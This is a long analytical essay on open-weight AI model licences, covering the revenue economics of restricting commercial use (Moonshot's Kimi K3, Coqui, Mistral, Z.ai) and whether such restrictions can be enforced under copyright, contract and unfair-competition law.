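The Open Source Initiative had not announced a decision by mid-September. Its executive director, Duane O'Brien, told members in *Linux's 35th Anniversary and the Open Frontier* (2026) that it had encouraged the Linux Foundation to submit the licence. He expected that finding out whether software licences and review procedures suit models would be "messy".

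If the Initiative approves OpenMDW-1.1, the licence will be on one of the lists the G7 relies on, and Nvidia's 19 models will plainly be Open Weights. Approval would not make them open source AI, because OpenMDW covers whatever a developer decides to publish and doesn't require anyone to publish training code or data. One participant in the *For Approval* thread assumed that no model released under it would meet the OSAID. If the Initiative rejects the licence, OpenMDW would still permit commercial use of the models, but their status as Open Weights would be as doubtful as Kimi K2's.

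## Restricting commercial use to earn revenue

Under Apache 2.0, MIT or OpenMDW, a hosting company can sell access to a model without paying the developer that trained it. Many developers who choose a restrictive licence want a share of the revenue.

Supporters of these restrictions argue that the developer has to recover the cost of training. If businesses may use the weights for free, other companies can sell the model and keep the proceeds. Restricting commercial use lets the developer charge the businesses that can afford to pay, while students, hobbyists and researchers still use the model for free. These users make the model known and find its faults, and some may later want to work for the developer.

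### Recovering the cost of training

Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025 that open-weight models cost a lot to develop and often have no reliable way to earn that money back. RedMonk quotes his conclusion: "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away."

High costs are a reason to earn money, but they don't by themselves favour one licence over another. A developer has already spent the money by the time it picks a licence, whether that is the CPML or Apache 2.0, so the choice should depend only on what each licence would bring in from then on.

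For now, investors are funding some developers. *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that Moonshot was closing a funding round at a valuation of $31.5 billion, even though open-weight AI loses money. In late July Moonshot raised more than $3.5 billion, nearly twelve times its annual recurring revenue (a projection of a year's sales from current business), which ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) put at $300 million in June. But investors expect income eventually, and Moonshot is preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong, so it has to show that someone will pay for its models.

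### Sales by other hosts

Money from hosting goes to whoever owns the servers. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to competing hosts and publishes what each charges. TMTPost's *免费的代价* ("The price of free"), a September 2026 comparison of Chinese developers, reports that Chinese models handled over 60 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter by mid-2026 but did not bring their developers matching income.

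Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, shows how far hosts can undercut a developer. Its licence requires large products to show the model's name but lets anyone sell access. TokenCalc's *Kimi K2.6* lists Moonshot's own price as $0.95 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $4.00 per million output tokens. Ten of the 13 standard offers for K2.6 on OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* page were cheaper for both input and output, and the cheapest cost less than half as much. The only offer at Moonshot's exact prices carried 8.6 per cent of the tokens, while an offer at $0.65 and $3.41 carried 41.6 per cent.

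These figures overstate what Moonshot lost, because OpenRouter attracts customers who compare prices. Some of the hosts' customers would never have bought from Moonshot, so serving them took nothing away from it. Interconnected points out that many businesses won't send sensitive data to systems that a Chinese company controls. Moonshot also lacks the computing capacity to serve everyone, and temporarily had to stop accepting new subscribers after it launched K3.

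This is a good objection to banning commercial use but a weak one to charging hosts, because Moonshot gains from any fee it collects on a sale it could never have made itself.

Businesses that run a model on their own machines don't buy the developer's hosted service. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a theoretical study of how developers set openness and prices, separates access to the weights from the freedom the licence gives. Under a non-commercial licence, a developer can release the weights and still charge these businesses for commercial use, whereas the K3 licence lets those of any size use the model for free. Moonshot gives up little revenue by this, since few customers could run K3 themselves.

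### How dual licensing works

A developer that owns all the rights in a model can license it to everyone for free on limited terms and sell broader licences to customers who need them. The free licence has to withhold something that customers will pay for. Copyleft alone isn't enough for weights, because a host can run them unchanged and so has no changes to share. The free licence therefore usually has to prohibit commercial use or hosting.

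Even a mild restriction can have commercial value in such a deal. Together AI, an American host that has a partnership with Moonshot, says in its *Model Library* that customers can build on Kimi models and remove the attribution the public licence requires.

The restriction should fall on users who can pay. The CPML's restriction does this badly because it covers the video maker who earns a few dollars from advertising but perhaps not the company with the safety video. A revenue threshold is a better measure of ability to pay, though a host can have high revenue and no profit. TMTPost reports that MiniMax's licence for its M3 model counts only the yearly revenue of the product that uses the model and sets the limit at $20 million. Sellers below the limit pay nothing, but they must display "Built with MiniMax M3" and notify MiniMax once.

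Collecting a share of revenue also requires knowing what the customer sold. *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*, an August 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says the talks were stuck on how to split revenue, who sees which data and how to audit the number of tokens. A small host that sells tokens directly can count them easily, but a large cloud company sells discounted yearly contracts that bundle many services. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, an analysis by Tencent's technology news service, notes that K3 might be one item in a contract worth tens of millions of dollars. Moonshot and the cloud company would have to agree how much of that contract's revenue to attribute to K3.

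Moonshot has an additional problem because it is Chinese. Interconnected explains that American hosts could previously download Kimi models and sell access without dealing with the company. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that it is unclear whether courts would let the government prohibit that. A contract with Moonshot is much easier to prohibit, because it is plainly a transaction with a foreign company. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist, so a licence that makes hosts sign agreements could shut Moonshot out of the American market.

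### What free users bring

The first Kimi model was closed. Interconnected says it was received so poorly that Moonshot decided to release the weights of later models, and that hardly anyone in the United States had heard of the company until programmers found those models cheap and effective. This is reasonable evidence that releasing weights for free increases adoption, though the later models were also better.

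A restriction could reduce that adoption. In April 2025, Willison wrote in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”* that Meta's Llama licence had become a liability because good alternatives now existed, and that it was "just limiting enough that it could be the deciding factor" for choosing another model. A non-commercial licence probably reduces adoption more, since an engineer who tries a model at home cannot then use it at work.

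Developers can get a model tested without releasing its weights. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai offered an unnamed model for free on OpenRouter. Six days later it identified the model as GLM-5.3-Flash and released the weights under the MIT licence. TMTPost reports that, by Z.ai's own count, the test had drawn more than 500,000 users and 13 million sessions. Z.ai paid for all the computing, a cost that a developer avoids when people run downloaded weights themselves.

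The claim about talent is harder to check. Researchers can study weights under a non-commercial licence almost as easily as under Apache 2.0, so a developer that restricts business use probably keeps most of any benefit this brings.

### A worked example

A restricted release pays better than a permissive one only if

*F* + *H*ᵣ > *H*ₚ + *G*

*F* is the income from licence fees minus the cost of collecting them. *H*ᵣ and *H*ₚ are the developer's profits from hosting the model itself under the restricted and permissive licences. *G* is whatever else the permissive release brings in that the restricted one doesn't, such as extra consulting work. The formula uses profit instead of sales because hosting takes a lot of computing, while licence fees cost little to collect.

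Suppose a company has trained a speech model and is choosing a licence. All the figures in the table are invented, and the amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

| | Permissive | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| What businesses spend on access to the model | 20 | 12 |
| Part of that spent with the developer | 5 | 6 |
| Developer's profit on its own hosting | 1.5 (30% of sales) | 2.4 (40% of sales) |
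| Fees from other hosts | 0 | 1.2 (20% of their sales) |
| Profit on consulting | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Cost of selling and enforcing licences | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **2.5** | **3.5** |

The restriction drives away 40 per cent of the business, yet the developer earns $1 million more. In the formula, *F* is 0.7 and *G* is 0.6, so the comparison is 3.1 against 2.1. The developer gains because it keeps half of a smaller market instead of a quarter of a larger one, faces less pressure to lower its price, and collects some revenue from everyone else.

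The result depends heavily on how many customers leave. If the other assumptions hold, the developer earns the same under either licence when businesses spend about $8.7 million on the restricted model, a drop of 57 per cent. If they spend only $6 million, the developer earns $1.7 million from the restricted release, less than it would have earned from the permissive one.

Whether restricting commercial use earns more also depends on what else the developer sells. Suppose the developer makes chips, and wide use of the model brings it $5 million in chip profits instead of $1 million from consulting. If the restriction cuts those profits in the same proportion as before, to $2 million, the permissive release earns $6.5 million in total and the restricted one earns $5.1 million.

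### Coqui

Coqui offered both commercial licences and a paid service, the two sources of income for a restricted release, but it ended the service 88 days after launching XTTS and closed soon afterwards. We can't tell from this whether the restriction was a mistake, because Coqui never published how many licences it sold or what the service earned, and there was no permissive release of the same model to compare. Under Apache 2.0, Coqui might have closed sooner because any host could have sold XTTS, or it might have found consulting work or a buyer. Coqui also had little funding, and 88 days is a short time for a business customer to test a speech model, get a lawyer's approval and sign a contract.

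The price may have been too low to support a company in any case. If the unsourced figure of about $365 a year for small businesses is right, Coqui would have needed some 2,700 such customers to earn $1 million a year. Making that many small sales would also have required a quicker process than exchanging emails.

### What the hosts of Kimi K3 charge

Moonshot's hosting clause is a better test because many companies sell K3 and their prices are public. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) reports seven hosts on OpenRouter on 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot released the weights. Most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

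Wallstreetcn found this suspicious, because hosts pay different amounts for hardware and would normally set different prices, but it found no evidence that Moonshot had fixed them. Hosts may instead copy the developer's price at first. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the plain MIT licence, LLM Stats listed two outside hosts, and both charged the same $1.40 and $4.40 as Z.ai. The price match at K3's launch is therefore weak evidence that the licence had any effect.

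Prices later spread out. By late November, OpenRouter listed 28 offers of K3 from 19 hosts. Ten still charged $3 for input and $15 for output, and they carried about a third of the tokens. Fourteen charged less than $3 for input, and six of those also charged less than $15 for output. The lowest output price was $9.50, and an offer at $9.60 had the largest share of traffic, 14.4 per cent.

| | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 |
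|---|---|---|
| Larger hosts need an agreement with Moonshot | No | Yes |
| Offers in the comparison | 13 | 28 |
| Cheaper than Moonshot's launch price on input and output | 10 | 6 |
| Lowest output price as a share of Moonshot's | 45% | 63% |

Hosts undercut Moonshot less often on K3 than on K2.6, and by smaller margins, as one would expect if the agreements protect Moonshot's own sales. The agreements could do this without setting prices. A host that gives Moonshot a share *s* of its revenue keeps 1 − *s* of each dollar, so to cover a cost of *c* it must charge at least *c*/(1 − *s*). At the 30 per cent Moonshot has reportedly sought from large customers, a host that spends $10 to produce a million tokens of output must charge about $14.29 to break even. Moonshot pays no such share, so with the same costs it could charge $14.29 and keep the extra $4.29.

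But K2.6 is an older and smaller model, and hosts have had longer to compete on it. Demand for K3 may also have been strong enough that hosts didn't need to cut prices. The terms of the signed agreements are not public, and a host whose group earns under $20 million a year needs no agreement, so it isn't possible to work out from prices how much Moonshot collects.

Wallstreetcn calculates that Moonshot would earn $200 million a year, two thirds of its projected yearly revenue in June, if other hosts sold $1 billion of Kimi services a year and paid it an average share of 20 per cent. That projection had tripled since early March, while Moonshot's licences still let anyone host its models, so the later restriction on hosting cannot explain that growth.

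### Mistral

At Mistral's price for Voxtral TTS, a call centre whose system speaks a million characters a day would pay about $5,800 a year. Many businesses would rather pay that than maintain a server to run the model themselves. Those customers would probably have paid Mistral or a rival host under Apache 2.0 too. The restriction earns Mistral extra money from businesses that would otherwise have run the model themselves or chosen a cheaper host. Mistral doesn't publish what each model earns, so outsiders can't tell how many such businesses there are.

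### Developers who are paid in other ways

RedMonk calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model", and the developers it describes use them to sell something else. NVIDIA wants to sell chips, and the profit on them can cover the cost of its Nemotron models. IBM sells consulting and software around its Granite models, which it publishes under Apache 2.0. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* adds that IBM charges for hosted access to some of the same models, so a permissive licence doesn't rule out hosted sales. Similarly, Alibaba's cloud sells fine-tuning and hosting for smaller Qwen models. Google and Meta can pay for models with advertising revenue.

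These companies gain from anyone's use of their models, including use on a competitor's servers. A start-up that sells only models has no second business to benefit in this way, so the revenue argument is strongest for companies like Coqui. Alibaba seems to draw the line by model size. It gives the small ones away but wants a share of revenue from large users of its biggest, which few customers can run without a cloud company.

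Z.ai is harder to explain with the revenue argument, because selling access to models is its main business. Its GLM-5.2 has the MIT licence, and the company earns money from its API and from coding subscriptions at $12.60 to $112 a month, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. TMTPost reports that 86.5 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from its own platform. In TMTPost's view, the permissive licence spreads the model widely and eventually leads users back to that platform, whereas a developer that relies on other companies to host its models has to charge them through the licence.

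The second half of that explanation doesn't fit Moonshot well. TMTPost also reports that over 70 per cent of Moonshot's revenue comes from its programming interface, so both companies mainly sell access themselves. A simpler explanation may be that Moonshot is short of computing capacity and needs other hosts to serve its customers.

The income of four Chinese developers shows no clear advantage from restricting commercial use. Most of the figures come from Wallstreetcn's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, a report on Moonshot's planned share listing.

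| Developer | Terms for hosts and sellers | Reported income in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | K3: hosts in groups above $20 million a year need an agreement | Recurring revenue above $300 million in mid-June, before K3 |
| MiniMax | M3: sellers above $20 million a year need written authorisation | $117 million in the first half; recurring revenue above $800 million in August |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3-Flash: MIT | 954 million yuan (about $142 million) in the first half; recurring revenue of $1.6 billion in August |
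| DeepSeek | V4 Pro: MIT | About 475 million yuan ($71 million) in the first seven months |

Z.ai and DeepSeek have the most permissive terms for hosts, and Z.ai reports the highest recurring revenue. These figures should be treated with caution. Wallstreetcn notes that "recurring revenue" can mean either subscriptions or recent sales scaled up to a full year, and that Z.ai and MiniMax haven't said which they mean. Z.ai's August figure is more than five times its annualised first-half revenue. The companies also sell different products, and MiniMax earns money from work unrelated to its public licence, such as an Arabic model it built for a Saudi state-owned company.

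Z.ai has also begun to add conditions. The custom licence for its flagship GLM-5.3 requires hosts in corporate groups that earn more than $10 billion a year to pass a safety review by Z.ai before commercial use. Wallstreetcn interprets this as a safety measure rather than a way to charge, because the threshold is so high.

DeepSeek and Z.ai also have support that a small European or American developer may lack. RedMonk points to China's $8 billion National AI Industry Investment Fund, which helps subsidise both. But Moonshot benefits too, so state money doesn't explain why one developer restricts hosting and another doesn't.

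Permissive releases limit what everyone else can charge. Wallstreetcn expects Moonshot's bargaining power to fall as soon as another open model matches K3 at a lower cost or under a looser licence, and treats 30 per cent as the most a leading model can ask. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which also covers Kimi K3, concludes that competitive pressure falls mainly on the model itself, and that American laboratories that depend on selling their models may see their margins shrink before they have built other advantages. A restrictive licence keeps other hosts from undercutting the developer on its own model, but it doesn't stop them from offering a rival model that anyone may host for free.

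A developer can also restrict commercial use temporarily by delaying the release of a model's weights. RedMonk observes that Chinese companies typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American companies have often taken a hundred days or more, and thinks the motive for delay is now mostly commercial. During the delay, customers can get the model only from the developer. Afterwards the developer can release the weights under Apache 2.0 and satisfy the Open Source Definition, which doesn't regulate the timing of releases. A delay brings in less than a lasting share of hosts' revenue, but it requires no audits or negotiations.

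### The database companies

MongoDB, Elastic and Redis had the same dispute over database and search software. Each released its software under an open source licence, and cloud companies then sold hosted versions. MongoDB moved from the Affero GPL to its Server Side Public License in 2018. Elastic replaced Apache 2.0 with restrictive terms in 2021, and Redis dropped the BSD licence in 2024. Amazon responded to Elastic with a fork called OpenSearch, and several cloud companies backed a fork of Redis called Valkey.

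Elastic returned to open source in 2024 and Redis in 2025, both by offering the Affero GPL as a licence option. Willison, who had expected to make little use of a new Redis feature because of its licence, was pleased. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and had rejoined the company, wrote that he "truly wanted" his new code to be open source and that colleagues had been discussing the change for a long time.

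Critics of restriction can fairly cite these reversals as evidence that lost goodwill matters. But MongoDB kept its restrictive licence, and neither Elastic nor Redis went back to the permissive licence it had dropped. Elastic returned to open source only after Amazon had committed to a separate product, when Elastic's restrictive terms had little left to protect.

Programmers can take the last open version of a database and keep improving it, which is how OpenSearch and Valkey began. Models are harder to improve this way, which limits the comparison. Hosts can keep selling Kimi K2.6, but turning it into a rival to K3 would take a great deal of computing, so Moonshot has less to fear from a fork than Redis had.

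The other difference makes it harder for Moonshot to retreat from a restrictive licence. The Affero GPL gave Elastic and Redis a compromise, because some cloud companies would rather pay than publish their changes. Hosts that run K3 unchanged would have no changes to publish, so the same licence would give them little reason to pay Moonshot. If Moonshot lost too many customers by restricting K3, it would have to choose between a looser restriction and letting hosts sell access to the model without paying.

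## Whether restrictions on model weights can be enforced

Moonshot can demand a share of revenue from the hosts of Kimi K3 only if they would face consequences for ignoring the licence. The weights are on a public website, and nothing technical stops a cloud company from downloading them and selling access in breach of the licence. If one did, Moonshot would have to sue under copyright law, contract law or both.

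Copyright applies to everyone, while a contract binds only those who agreed to it. If Moonshot owns copyright in the weights, a host that copies them without permission infringes it, even if nobody there has read the licence, and a court can order the host to stop. The usual remedy for breach of contract is compensation for the resulting loss.

Even where copyright exists, American courts enforce only a licence's conditions through copyright and treat its other promises as contract terms. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an appeals court treated the terms of an open source software licence as conditions, so such licences can be enforced through copyright even though nobody signs them. Coqui worded the CPML's terms as both conditions and promises.

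### Copyright in weights

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, make the fullest case that copyright doesn't cover weights. They start from the US Copyright Office's policy on AI-generated material, which requires a person to have had creative control over a work and to have formed its expressive elements. The Office compares someone who types a prompt to a client instructing an artist. Henderson and Lemley argue that developers have no more control over a model's weights than such a client has over the artist's work. Developers choose the data and the training method, but the training program sets each of the billions of numbers.

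They also argue that weights are functional. American copyright excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation, and weights are the procedure by which a model turns an input into an output.

No American court has settled whether restrictions on model weights can be enforced. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), a legal guide whose US chapter is by the law firm Sidley Austin, reports that as of mid-2026 no decision had squarely established copyright in weights, and considers copyright protection unlikely. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget that a weights file is "basically data at that point".

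The best argument that copyright protects weights compares them with a compiled program. People can't read machine code either, yet American courts have held since the 1980s that copying it is infringement. Anyone who downloads a model copies the whole file, whereas many of the cases that denied protection to functional software involved copying only an interface. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates something a programmer wrote, so the machine code carries over a human author's expression. In training there is no such text to translate. This seems right for weights as a whole, though a court might see more human authorship in a small model whose developer chose every training recording by hand.

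A developer could instead claim copyright in its selection of training data. American law protects a creative selection, but not the facts or works selected, and filtering a copy of the public web by automatic rules involves little creativity. The developer would also have to show that the weights are substantially similar to the collection, which the UK High Court's decision in Getty Images' case against Stability AI suggests could be hard. According to IP Defender's *UK Court Rules AI Model Weights Not Infringing Copies*, the court found that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not infringing copies because the model had never stored the images. That case was about other people's rights in the training data, but the same reasoning would apply to a developer who called its weights a copy of its own data. Many developers would also be reluctant to argue this while denying in other lawsuits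 that their models contain the works they trained on.

Copyright probably does protect the code that runs a model, but this gives the developer little control, because other programs can usually load the same weights. Coqui could not use copyright in its code against XTTS users at all, because it released the toolkit that runs the model under an open source licence.

British and European law give developers slightly stronger grounds for enforcing restrictions on weights. The UK protects some computer-generated works that have no human author, and treats whoever made the arrangements necessary to create the work as its author. A developer could argue that its weights are such a work, though it would have to persuade a court that a table of learned numbers is a literary work. This argument may not be available for long, because the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*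 reviews the protection and the government's preferred option is to repeal it, according to RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*.

The EU has a separate right that protects investment in databases, and lawyers have debated whether it extends to model weights, for example in Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* The right covers investment in obtaining, checking or presenting contents that can be consulted individually. Weights fit this description poorly, because training creates them instead of collecting them, and a single weight means nothing without the others.

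A Chinese court has protected a model under unfair-competition law rather than copyright. On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment for Douyin against Yiruike, the company behind the B612 app, over a model that turns pictures into comic-style images. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025) reports that the court rejected copyright protection but found a breach of Douyin's competitive interest. The structure and parameters of AI models "constitute competitive interests", in the words quoted by China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025). According to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*, the Supreme People's Court released a list of typical unfair-competition cases that September to keep lower courts consistent,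 and the list also covered model weights.

This is the most promising law for a developer like Moonshot, because it can apply to a company that never agreed to any terms. But Yiruike had used Douyin's model without authorisation, whereas Moonshot invites everyone to download K3. A court would have to decide whether going beyond the terms of a public release is also unfair.

Other kinds of protection help even less once a developer has published the weights. Trade secret law protects information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Bare numbers are unlikely to qualify for a patent. Heather Meeker, the lawyer who worked on the CPML with Coqui, wrote in *Apple Releases an Almost Open Source AI Model* that it was not clear any patent rights could exist in the Apple model itself. If no patent rights exist in XTTS, the patent licence in the CPML grants nothing.

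### What a contract can do

A developer without copyright in its model weights can still sue a user who agreed to its terms and then broke them. American courts generally enforce terms that a user must click to accept, but are much less willing to enforce terms that are only posted on a website. Henderson and Lemley note that anyone downloading Llama or Stable Diffusion from the official source has to accept the terms first. Coqui's toolkit also prompts users to accept terms.

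Suppose a hobbyist accepts the CPML in the toolkit, fine-tunes XTTS and uploads the result to another site without the licence. A publisher downloads that copy and sells audiobooks made with it. Coqui could sue the hobbyist for breaking the duty to pass on the licence. If copyright covers the weights, the publisher is infringing because it has no permission to use them. If copyright doesn't cover them, Coqui has no claim against the publisher, which never agreed to the licence, and the hobbyist probably couldn't afford to pay for the loss.

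*Beyond the source code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026) cites a study by Jewitt and colleagues in which 35.5 per cent of the steps from a model to an application dropped the model's restrictive clauses entirely. Yuskeselieva adds that developers who use a model through a host's servers never receive the file, so they don't come across its licence unless they look for it. It is still easier to enforce the licence against the host, because the host is a known company that obtained the weights itself.

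In the United States, even a user who clicked to accept a licence may have a defence. Contract claims arise under state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides, or "preempts", state-law rights equivalent to copyright. Preemption can stop a company from using a contract to recreate a right that Congress chose not to grant, but appeals courts disagree about how far it goes.

*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) is the most useful precedent for a non-commercial licence. ProCD sold a database of telephone listings under a licence that came with the product and forbade commercial use. Zeidenberg bought a copy and resold the listings online. The court enforced the licence even though it assumed that copyright didn't protect the listings, reasoning that a contract affects only its parties while copyright binds everyone. Many courts still follow the decision. Weights under a non-commercial licence look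 very similar to ProCD's listings.

The federal appeals court in New York reached the opposite conclusion in 2022. The website Genius accused Google of copying its transcriptions of song lyrics in breach of its terms of use. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that copyright law preempted its contract claim because the claim only sought to control copying. In 2024 a California judge, William Alsup, applied a broader form of preemption against X, which had sued a company for collecting and selling X users' public posts. He found that X was using terms it imposed on hundreds of millions of people to build a "private copyright system". He distinguished this from a contract that two sophisticated parties negotiate at arm's length.

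Henderson and Lemley think that courts following *ProCD* will almost certainly uphold a ban on commercial use of weights, because it resembles a requirement to pay for that use. The New York court might not uphold it. Judge Alsup's reasoning would also count against the developer, since he treated X's wish to be paid as a point against X. Henderson and Lemley add that a developer who wants payment can ask for it directly, whereas a non-commercial term may keep a business out at any price. The CPML has that effect now that nobody sells commercial licences, while K3's licence instead requires large hosts to make an agreement with Moonshot.

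Courts are least likely to enforce bans on training competing models. These bans resemble the restriction in the Genius case, and courts have refused to enforce copyright licences that stop a licensee from competing. In *Shadow Derivatives*, McCabe (2026) uses the word "workaround" for contracts that allocate what AI systems learn. Bans on harmful uses, such as impersonating a real person, have a better chance because they protect more than the developer's control over copies. As of May 2025, nobody had tested use-based restrictions in court, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025).

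These are predictions, and Lemley has argued since the 1990s against giving such mass-market licences too much force. But they suggest that Moonshot's signed agreements with hosts are much more likely to be enforceable than its licence file. A cloud company that has negotiated a contract can hardly deny having agreed to it, and even Judge Alsup's reasoning allows for such deals. The closest case now in litigation is also between two companies with a contract. According to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight*, Fastcase, which supplies legal data, sued its customer Alexi for allegedly training a commercial research product on data licensed for a narrower purpose.

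### Licences with no copyright behind them

If copyright doesn't cover weights, the non-commercial licence on Voxtral TTS has almost no legal effect. That licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, imposes no conditions on anything a person could lawfully do without it. Creative Commons included that rule to protect exceptions such as fair use, but it would also let a call centre run Voxtral TTS on its own graphics card. The centre would still need to respect any separate rights in the voice recordings that came with the model.

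The CPML has a similar weakness because it defines "use" as only those acts that need one of its licences. If nobody needs a licence to run the weights, a user could argue that the payment rule never applies. Coqui would answer that users agreed to the terms as obligations and that the opening sentence allows only non-commercial use. Both readings are possible, but courts often interpret unclear wording against the party that wrote it.

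If copyright doesn't cover model weights, it can't be used to enforce the conditions of open source licences either. A developer would have no copyright claim against someone who removed the MIT notice from a model, or who improved a model under the GPL and kept the new version secret. Moonshot's requirement to display "Kimi K2" would be just as weak against a company that never clicked to accept it. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* reports that in March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched a model built on DeepSeek V3 after deleting the original MIT licence file. Without copyright in the weights, DeepSeek could do little except complain publicly.

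RedMonk concludes that open source licences can't be used for weights if copyright doesn't apply. That is too pessimistic for users, who don't need permission to copy something nobody owns. But they can't be certain that the developer has no other right to assert, which is why OpenMDW licenses other rights as well as copyright. Developers who rely on copyleft or non-commercial terms lose the most if copyright doesn't apply. A business that operates in several countries can't plan around American law alone, because a court in China or the UK might protect the same weights.

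### Who could own the speech XTTS generates

The CPML limits what people may do with recordings made by XTTS, which is harder to justify than a limit on the model. OpenAI avoids this problem by assigning any rights in ChatGPT's output to the user, and Google avoided it by claiming no rights in what people generated with Gemma.

Several people may have rights in a generated recording, but Coqui is probably not among them. If XTTS reads a novel aloud, the novelist owns the words. The person whose voice XTTS copies may be able to object under laws that protect identity. In the United States, the sound itself probably has no copyright unless a person contributed enough creative work to it. In the UK, Mishcon de Reya expects copyright to continue covering AI-generated sound recordings even if the government repeals protection for other computer-generated works. But British law gives that copyright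 to the producer, the person who arranged for the recording to be made, who is normally the user who chose the text and voice and ran the model.

Chinese courts also focus on the user, and have become stricter. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Intellectual Property 2026* that the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim in September 2025 because the plaintiff couldn't produce complete records of how the work was generated.

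Coqui could argue that speech generated by XTTS is a derivative work of the model. It would need to hold copyright in the weights and show that the speech is substantially similar to them, but a spoken sentence doesn't resemble a table of numbers. The claim would be stronger if XTTS repeated a recording that Coqui owned, though users mostly want the model to say new things in other voices.

Coqui's remaining claim is under its contract with the person who ran the model. A court that follows *ProCD* might make a video maker who clicked "yes" pay for selling narration. Most AI companies would find their losses from such a breach hard to measure, but Coqui sold commercial licences and could claim the missing fee. A radio station that bought the narration from the video maker would owe Coqui nothing. The output clause therefore affects few people other than careful users who accept the terms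 and read them.

### Enforcement so far

When Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023, the company sent takedown notices under American copyright law to GitHub, where people had posted copies. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up as the model spread and recipients began to contest the notices. In 2025 they knew of no developer that had sought damages or a court order for a breach of its model terms, even where the misuse was plain. A developer that has released its weights also cannot cut off a user by suspending their account, as a company that runs its own model can.

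Developers have reasons not to sue to enforce their licences. Many train their models on material from websites whose terms forbid such use, so winning could strengthen the websites' case against them. If they lost, every user would know that the licence has no force.

The best-known dispute over a model licence ended within days and without a lawsuit. Cursor launched its Composer 2 coding model to more than a million daily users on 19 March 2026, and its announcement didn't mention Kimi K2.5. Within hours, an independent developer found the link between the two models in data that Cursor's servers returned. K2.5's licence requires any commercial product earning more than $20 million a month to display the model's name. Users in a Hacker News discussion cited reports that Cursor's revenue had passed $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month.

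Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, confirmed the base model the next day. He said it accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used for Composer 2, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The licence covers anything derived from K2.5, whatever the share. Robinson also wrote that Cursor was following the licence. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, admitted that it "was a miss to not mention the Kimi base", Dataconomy reports. Moonshot then issued the statement that Willison reproduces, describing Cursor's access through the host Fireworks AI as authorised.

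It remains unclear whether Cursor ever had to display K2.5's name. The model's licence lets anyone host it, so Fireworks needed no authorisation to do so. The partnership may have released Fireworks's customers from the duty to show the name. Anonymous Hacker News users claimed that two Moonshot employees had posted that Cursor had no licence, then deleted the posts. If so, the employees may not have known about the arrangement, or the companies may have settled the matter afterwards. Yuskeselieva thinks the public record suggests that the companies resolved it between themselves.

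Publicity worked much faster than a lawsuit would have, and one Hacker News user said Moonshot could watch its licence "enforced by the Internet". Publicity works best when the company is famous and wants good relations with the developer, and when outsiders can identify the model. Yuskeselieva cites a method by Nikolić and colleagues that queries two models to test whether one derives from the other. The method was right in 90 to 95 per cent of the cases it flagged, but nobody is likely to use it to check which model a small audiobook publisher is running.

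Cautious companies also obey terms that a court might not enforce. Henderson and Lemley object that this discourages legitimate research and competition, and would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI to forbid. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) consider penalties for companies that include many unenforceable terms.

### Using a model after its licensor has closed

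Whoever now holds Coqui's rights in XTTS could still sue a commercial user. Eren Gölge's remark that no one would own those rights is a weak defence, because an American court would want clear evidence that Coqui meant to give up its copyright, and Gölge refused in the same discussion to move XTTS to an open source licence.

The amounts at stake are probably small. If Coqui's licence cost about $365 a year, which is an unsourced figure, a small firm that sold narration made with XTTS for three years without a licence saved about $1,100 in fees. A court could treat that as the loss under either contract or copyright. If copyright protects the weights, the owner could also ask for the firm's profits from the infringement and an order to stop using the model. In the United States, the owner generally has three years to bring a copyright claim, but each new infringement starts a new period, so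 a firm that keeps using XTTS could still be sued.

The CPML gives the firm some protection by allowing 30 days to correct violations. The firm could replace XTTS after receiving a letter about the violation, though the clause doesn't expressly cancel a claim for the earlier years. A firm that records audiobooks could easily replace the model in a month, but this would be hard for one that has built XTTS into telephone systems at its customers' offices.

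A buyer of Coqui's rights would also struggle to make money from them. The buyer would have to identify commercial users of a model that anyone can run privately, show that they accepted the terms or that copyright covers the weights, and then collect a modest fee from each. A claim is most likely against a company that has become rich enough to justify the cost of a lawsuit.

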